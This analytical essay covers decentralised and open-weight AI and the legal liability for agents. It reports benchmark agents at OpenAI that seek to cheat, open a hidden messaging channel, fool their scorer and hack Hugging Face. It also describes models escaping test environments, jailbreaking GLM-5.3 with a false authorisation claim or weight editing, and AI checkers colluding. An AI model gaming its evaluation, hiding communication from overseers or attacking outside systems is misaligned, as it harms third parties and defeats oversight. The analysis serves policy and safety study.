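Goertzel's comparison between a decentralised network and an immune system combines two claims. One is that defenders are better off when anyone can use good AI tools. The other is that many AI systems would keep each other in check. An attack in July 2026 is useful evidence on both. The victim used an open-weight model to investigate it, and hundreds of agents that could have restrained each other worked together instead.

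### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test at OpenAI. In early July, the company set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

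*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for METR, reports that some agents had impossible tasks because nobody could exploit the flaws they had been given. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found that all the agents installed software through the same internal store, and that they could leave each other messages by creating folders in it. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

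The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their logs and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they started several large joint projects to fool the scorer, and about 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Two flaws in how the site processed datasets let it run code on a Hugging Face machine. From there, the agents collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that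 the agents used existing methods with new speed and autonomy.

The agent counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to review over a thousand very long logs, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What an open model added to the defence

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and none of the credentials in the logs left the company.

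DeepLearning.AI's *When guardrails go wrong* calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Another DeepLearning.AI letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, describes a similar but less dramatic case in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

Both cases show that defenders need a capable model that will handle attack code, but not that everyone else needs the same model. A company with a closed model could approve defenders in advance and give them a less restricted version, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted security teams. But approval that takes a week would come too late for a weekend attack, small firms may never get it, and Hugging Face would still have had to send its credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face recommends having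 a capable model ready to run privately before an attack, and adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on closed services.

It also isn't clear that the defence ended the attack. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July when their runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended that day. GLM-5.2's clearest contribution was helping Hugging Face find out what the agents had reached.

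### How well closed laboratories contain their systems

OpenAI kept its weights private throughout, but this didn't protect Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environments before. Those escapes stayed inside the company, and OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. He said that Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and a testing company called Irregular had all had similar incidents in the past year or so, and that the industry hadn't taken basic precautions.

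Anthropic's case was serious too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

These incidents are strong evidence that keeping a model's weights private doesn't contain its actions. They are much weaker evidence that open developers would do better, because the big closed companies run more of these tests, with more capable models, and nobody has published the rate of incidents per test for either kind of developer. A closed company can also stop every copy of its model once it understands the problem, which the developer of an open model can't do.

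Still, the company has to know something is wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI published its statement on 21 July. The public first heard about the failure from the victim, which is a good reason not to rely on closed laboratories to notice and report their own accidents.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The open model that Hugging Face used soon had a much stronger successor, GLM-5.3. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not only a few closed companies. Z.ai then published the model's weights.

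Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the open-weight GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model whose release Anthropic had restricted in April. In a test on the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

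Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a session in which the model worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a malicious web page that could read a visitor's files. In another session, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The smaller model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40.

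GLM-5.3 refused plainly malicious requests. It complied 64% of the time when the researchers claimed to be running an authorised security exercise, and every time after they altered its weights to remove its refusals. These techniques didn't work on Claude, partly because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

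Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so outside tests matter here. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the leading American models. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

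Such scores may partly reflect memorisation. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, Irregular found that about 80% of the successful runs it examined involved code the model had memorised. Chrome's JavaScript code is public, so memorisation may have helped in Anthropic's test too. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation does little to weaken the comparison with Mythos Preview. It is also an unlikely explanation for GLM-5.3 finding flaws that nobody had reported.

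### What the critics answered

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic sells closed models and is considering a stock market listing. It also says that this part of the study found little new, because people often publish open models with the refusals removed, and that running the full GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power. The cost would stop many amateurs but not a well-funded criminal group, and the $20.40 attack used the smaller model.

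Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, looked for evidence of harm from GLM-5.3. As of 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But Anthropic had asked for independent government testing, and its chief executive had already rejected a ban. The lack of attributed attacks is also only modestly reassuring, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, as Hugging Face couldn't when it published its disclosure.

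By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he writes about "Black October", a run of critical security flaws revealed in widely used software such as GitLab. He thinks this is when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks more people are now working to repair the internet, and that the strain on emergency security teams "seems like the system working".

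The number of disclosed flaws goes up whether attackers or defenders find them, so it can't settle the argument. A more useful measure would be how many flaws attackers exploited before a repair was available, and whether they used open-weight models to do it.

### Why software is easier to defend than people

A defender who finds a software flaw can fix it once and send the fix to everyone, which protects anyone who installs it from attacks that use the flaw. Saxe thinks AI has so far favoured defenders because it can find bugs in bulk and watch networks better than people can. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before models like GLM-5.3 were available to everyone.

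That success is an argument for giving defenders a model first and everyone else later, but not for keeping it closed forever or publishing it on the first day. The time available is shrinking, however. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the lag on cyber tasks has fallen to four to seven months, from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

Repairs also protect people only once they are installed. If a model can turn a published flaw into an attack in eight hours, someone who updates their browser once a week could be exposed for days. Many OpenClaw users took much longer than a week to update. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns that attackers can also search for unknown flaws in private, where no provider sees their requests, and can run long romance and investment scams with little supervision, which software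 updates don't prevent.

Governments seem to have accepted that they can't keep this ability away from attackers. In June, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, because open-weight models have caught up so quickly.

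Hugging Face was able to recover from its attack by closing the two flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. Hacked computers can usually be restored, although some harm from hacking is permanent, such as the publication of someone's medical records, and an attack on a hospital can kill people.

A pandemic is different because a virus copies itself and nobody can send a repair to every human body. Suppose an engineered virus starts with 100 infected people and the number doubles every five days. If nothing slows it, more than 100 million people will have been infected after 100 days. In 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Giving thousands of laboratories an open model might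 speed up the design, which was already the fastest step.

The best biological defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, testing waste water for new diseases and stockpiling good masks, therefore have to be in place before an attack. An open model could help people plan these measures, but somebody still has to pay for them and carry them out. So a few months' head start for defenders could make it reasonable to release a model that is good at hacking, while a model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus might need to stay closed for years.

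### Whether variety limits the damage

The second part of the immune system comparison is about variety. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a program with a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If they all use the same program, there is a 10% chance that every hospital is vulnerable and a 90% chance that none is. If each uses a different program and the flaws are independent, about ten hospitals will probably be vulnerable, and the chance that at least one will be is over 99.99%.

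The expected number of vulnerable hospitals is ten in both cases, but variety makes it very unlikely that all the hospitals will fail together. This is a big advantage when each failure is local, because the other 90 hospitals can take patients and warn each other. Variety is a disadvantage when one failure is enough for a catastrophe. A varied population of AGIs would be less likely to all fail because of a shared flaw, but more likely to include at least one that helps somebody make a bioweapon.

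Counting projects also overstates how varied open systems are, because thousands of agents may run on the same few models, such as GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, and share their flaws.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how little protection numbers alone can provide. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined in anyway. The attack went ahead even though one agent declined to take part. In its reasoning, quoted in a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, that agent called the activity malicious.

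This was a poor test of a varied population, because all the agents came from one company and were trying to pass the same benchmark. Agents that belonged to Hugging Face, a bank and a government might have reacted differently. But anyone who expects AI systems to check each other has to explain why their goals would differ, and what a system could do about behavior that conflicts with its own goals.

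### General ability from many limited agents

A group of agents can also be more capable than any of its members. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that AGI first appears this way, as a "patchwork" of agents that are each too limited to count as AGI. Suppose a company wants to know whether to buy a competitor, and no single agent can do the whole job. A group could still do it if one agent finds the accounts, another extracts the figures, a third builds a financial model, and a fourth divides up the work and writes the advice.

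If this happens across an open network, no single developer will have built the AGI. Each developer could test its own agent and truthfully report that the agent was limited. The group's overall ability might jump when someone added one missing skill or a better way to coordinate, even though none of the existing agents had changed.

Something similar happened on a small scale in OpenAI's test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. This shows why testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together, though it isn't a case of AGI emerging from weak parts, because these agents ran on very capable models.

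Tomašev and colleagues propose putting agents in controlled markets. Each agent would have an identity, a reputation and transaction records that people could audit. "Circuit breakers" would halt activity that grew dangerously fast, much as a stock exchange suspends trading in a crash. They would combine these markets with safety requirements for each agent, live monitoring and outside regulation.

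This would give a population of agents some of an immune system's organisation. But somebody would have to run the market, decide who could enter, and control the circuit breakers. A fully decentralised network might struggle to do this without concentrating power in a small group, which it was built to avoid. Owners of open agents could also trade outside the market, unless most of the useful services were inside.

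### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies the ways groups of AI systems can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents have the same goal but get in each other's way. For example, two self-driving cars trying to let an ambulance through might block the road because one learned to pull over to the left and the other to the right. More variety can make this worse, because independently built agents are less likely to share a convention.

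In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders as they compete. Two trading agents might drive a price down by racing to sell, or two military systems might each treat the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. An agent that watches a rival may be a useful check in peacetime but may also escalate a crisis.

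Collusion is the most direct problem for mutual checking, because the agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to report each other. Hammond and colleagues discuss petrol stations in Germany that began using pricing software. Where two neighbouring stations both used it, their profit margins rose, although there was no evidence that their owners had agreed to this. The programs may have learned that cutting prices didn't pay. AI systems that are supposed to inspect each other could similarly learn that leniency is rewarded.

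People can also do harm by combining systems that are fairly safe separately. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used a capable model with strong safeguards for the difficult but benign parts of a harmful task, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards for the rest. The pair succeeded far more often than either model did alone. This is a problem for both sides of the argument about openness, because a weak open model can be enough to get around a closed model's refusals.

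None of this makes a world with many AGIs worse than a world with one, because a single AGI, though it couldn't collude with rivals, would have none to stop it. Mutual checking seems most likely to work when the systems come from different developers, have owners with different interests, and can report a problem to someone with the power to act. Releasing more copies of a model does not by itself create any of these conditions.

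### Moltbook

Moltbook is one of the few real examples of a large group of agents with many owners. Entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents, most of them running OpenClaw, could post and reply while people watched. Its claimed membership reached about 1.5 million agents within days. The posts included announcements of a new religion, complaints about human owners, and proposals for languages that people couldn't read, and many observers thought an agent society was forming.

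Humans were probably behind much of this. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone and that the site's 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners. Moltbook had no reliable way to stop a person from registering thousands of agents or posting while pretending to be an agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous posts from human-directed ones. OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post on a regular schedule, while repeated instructions from a person make the timing irregular. Li traced six of the most famous episodes to the accounts that started them and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose timing suggested human involvement, and the others were mixed or had too few posts to judge. The method can't detect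 an owner's original instructions, so an agent that posted regularly might still have been told what to do, such as start a religion.

Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about whether agents left to themselves would cooperate, fight or check each other. Its security failure is better evidence about whether many independent systems defend better than a few. The agents had thousands of different owners, but they all depended on one website. Anyone who found its open database could take over agents' accounts and change posts that other agents would read, so a single planted instruction might have reached thousands of agents on their owners' computers. Human researchers at Wiz noticed the flaw and reported it, and Moltbook fixed it within hours.

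## Who is legally responsible for an open or ownerless project

If an agent on Moltbook had seriously harmed someone, the victim would have had to work out which of about 17,000 owners ran it, who wrote its software and who trained its model. Most product laws assume that one company made and sold the product, but open projects often have hundreds of makers and no seller.

Suppose volunteers write an agent framework called Valet, and a small foundation publishes it. A print shop in Lyon downloads Valet, gets an open-weight model from Hugging Face and runs both on its own computer. An employee tells the agent to clear out finished orders. One customer, Ana, had shared a folder of family photographs with the shop, and the agent deletes her originals. A specialist charges her €4,000 to recover them.

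Liability law determines whether anybody has to pay Ana back. Regulators might also fine somebody for breaking rules on AI or software security, but she wouldn't receive the money.

### Whom Ana could sue

| Who | Connection to the damage | Main obstacle for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The print shop | Let an agent delete customers' files | Few, since she was its customer |
| The employee | Typed a vague instruction | The employer usually pays |
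| Valet's volunteers | Wrote the deletion tool | She must show that a particular person was careless, and some are anonymous |
| The foundation | Published the official version | It may have little money and no reason to have known of a fault |
| The model's developer | Trained a model that acts on vague instructions | The fault could lie in Valet, the shop's settings or later retraining |
| Hugging Face | Stored the model | It had no say in how the shop used it |

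The shop is by far the easiest to sue, and it may have insurance. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, which makes it hard for the shop to recover any damages it pays from the volunteers. Ana never accepted the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't necessarily stop her from suing the volunteers, but she would still have to prove that they were at fault.

A revised European directive on defective products covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Ana would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts the loss of private data as damage. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect the volunteers and probably the foundation. But if a company had sold the shop a packaged version of Valet, the company would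 be liable for a defect, even one in the volunteers' code.

This seems a fair result for Ana. The people who made money from the agent or chose its permissions would pay, while a volunteer who had fixed a bug would not. It works much less well if a fraudster runs Valet, because the victim may be unable to find the fraudster, the only person who clearly owes them anything.

### The European Union's exemptions

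Valet is probably outside the EU's AI Act, because Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they fall under the Act's rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses or transparency. If the shop used Valet to sort job applications, that use would be high-risk, and the shop would probably take on the provider's duties in place of the volunteers because it had changed the system's purpose (Article 25).

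The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free, open models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and Article 54(6) exempts foreign providers of such models from appointing a representative in the EU. Providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. A model with an open licence doesn't qualify for the exemptions if its developer charges for access or keeps the weights private. Pluralis would have trouble qualifying because its contributors never get all the weights.

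These exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, though protecting it from theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause on regulation. The main dates are now:

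| Rule | Effect on open projects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | No exemption | February 2025; new bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 54) | Partial exemption | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by the first date |
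| Systemic risk (Article 55) | No exemption | Same dates |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | No exemption | Mostly 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | No exemption | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | No exemption | 2 August 2028 |

The 10^25 threshold applies to the whole model, however many people trained it. If 100 groups each contribute 2 × 10^23 calculations, the model reaches 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold, though no group came near it alone. Somebody has to add up the contributions and notify the Commission within two weeks. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures, and developers could avoid a threshold by splitting training between parties that report separately.

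The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, though the consortium itself can be the provider. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines aren't binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The guidelines suit Covenant-72B, since Covenant AI organised the training run, but they don't identify a provider for a project with no coordinator.

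Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with foundations more directly. It created a category called the open-source software steward, for organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Under Article 24, a steward must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators. If it helps develop the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Regulators can't fine stewards for breaking these rules. Manufacturers have had to report such flaws since 11 September 2026, while Article 24 and most of the Act apply from 11 December 2027.

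OpenClaw's foundation looks like a steward, and Valet's would too if Valet were meant for businesses to use. Individual contributors aren't stewards, so a framework that volunteers publish without setting up an organisation has no steward.

### The United States

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them, and the government's voluntary testing programme does not cover open-weight models.

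Reports differ on which models the August 2026 exemption covers. The Straits Times reported that it covered Chinese open models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering American ones. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the US government wants companies to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but it could review open models later if their capabilities increase sharply. These accounts would be consistent if the programme exempts all open models for now. Outsiders can't check, because the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework.

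The Open-Source AI Leadership Act wouldn't put safety duties on developers either. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from its sponsor's office, says the bill directs the Department of Commerce to promote American open models and publish assessments of foreign rivals, including their safeguards against misuse. To qualify as American, a model must come from "U.S. persons", and a model trained by strangers in several countries could have difficulty meeting that requirement. The House received the bill on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a subcommittee passed it five days later. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

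Other proposals are stricter but aim at large companies. A draft from June would require developers that have the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). The draft led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Officials would have to block an open-weight model before its release.

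Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so stricter bills have a better chance next year, though a Republican president could still veto them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches. A developer of open weights couldn't guarantee that a kill switch would work on copies on other people's computers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has already asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

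States have gone further. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar thresholds. Neither law exempts open weights, but nearly every volunteer-run project falls below the thresholds. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of California's compute threshold, and Marin's planned run would take about 1/40.

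Federal law could still override these states' laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would do so, while Representative Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than it.

It is also unclear how a revenue limit would apply to a token network. In April, Bittensor was issuing about 3,600 TAO a day, worth roughly $360 million a year at around $276 each. That money goes to thousands of miners, validators and subnet owners, and it could be counted as revenue for all of them or for none.

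### China and Singapore

Chinese developers face stricter rules when they offer a service to the public in China than when they publish weights for the world. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said China must encourage open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. The government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so its decision to allow DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 suggests it found the risks acceptable.

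Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this. China already checks people's identities online and watches what they post, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change the government's mind. If it did change its mind, it could act faster than the EU or the United States, but only against future releases.

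Singapore's OpenClaw guidance focuses on whoever deploys the agent. IMDA asks for stronger safeguards when a business uses OpenClaw, especially with customers, than when someone experiments at home. It advises against using the plain open-source version for critical systems, and wants every agent action to be traceable. The guidance isn't law. If Ana's print shop were in Singapore, her lawyer could still cite it as evidence of what a careful business would have done, though it would help her much less against the people who wrote Valet.

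### When nobody is the provider

These rules work fairly well for a company that releases weights, because officials know who trained and published the model, even if the company is abroad. They are harder to apply to a foundation. It has a name and an address, but its maintainers may work for other companies, as Steinberger does, and it may not be able to pay for much damage.

Legal responsibility is even harder to assign in a token network. Suppose Valet's volunteers close the foundation and move the agent to a blockchain, where it runs on strangers' computers, customers pay in tokens, and token holders vote on changes. If the agent then deletes Ana's photographs, there may be no print shop to sue, and a regulator looking for the provider might find only a list of anonymous wallets.

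American courts have begun to rule on such networks in financial cases. In 2023, a federal court ordered Ooki DAO, a trading network governed by token holders, to pay a $643,542 penalty after nobody appeared to defend it. In 2024, another judge allowed a lawsuit to go ahead on the theory that Lido DAO was a general partnership, with some of its large investors as partners. These were early rulings, and the Lido decision didn't settle who was liable.

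Partnership liability is harsh because each partner can owe the whole debt. Someone with $50 of tokens who voted once could in theory owe as much as a fund with $5 million. In practice, a victim would sue the fund, since it has money and a known address. The Lido judge dismissed one investor from the case because the complaint didn't show that it had taken a meaningful part in running the network.

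A fully automatic system may be even harder to take legal action against. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the US Treasury had no power to sanction the unchangeable programs of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could own them. Bittensor is easier to target for now, because three people hold the keys to its upgrades.

### Ways to close the gap

One option is to make a network a legal entity. Since July 2024, Wyoming has let decentralised groups with at least 100 members register as a special kind of non-profit association. The association can sign contracts and be sued, while its members are generally not liable for its debts. Ana could then sue the association, but registration is optional, and the association may have no money.

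Another option is to hold people responsible according to how much they control the project in practice, whatever their title. Those who approve upgrades or collect fees would have to answer for what they could have prevented. But a project could escape responsibility by throwing away its upgrade keys, which would also remove the easiest way to fix or stop it. A sensible law would therefore also have to hold people responsible for deliberately launching a system that nobody could stop.

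Lawmakers could also require businesses that deploy agents to carry insurance. If 10,000 firms each paid €50 a year, they would raise €500,000, enough for 125 claims like Ana's. Insurers could encourage firms to turn the sandbox on by charging more when it was off. The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour instead rewards laboratories that test models before an open release.

The main objection to new duties is that they would drive volunteers away. Someone who fixes bugs for free won't pay a lawyer to find out whether it is safe to continue. If the volunteers left, projects like OpenClaw would get fewer repairs and depend more on OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies that can afford lawyers. Open-source groups made this complaint about the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU responded by adding the lighter rules for stewards. So lawmakers can protect volunteers without exempting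 everyone who uses their work.

That compromise is much less convincing for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. The damage would be the same whether the developer was a rich company or a few students, so revenue or volunteer status would be a poor basis for an exemption. Liability wouldn't deter developers with little money much, since a foundation with €2 million could pay only 0.02% of €10 billion in damage. The law would have to require tests before such a model is released, and let officials refuse permission if it fails.
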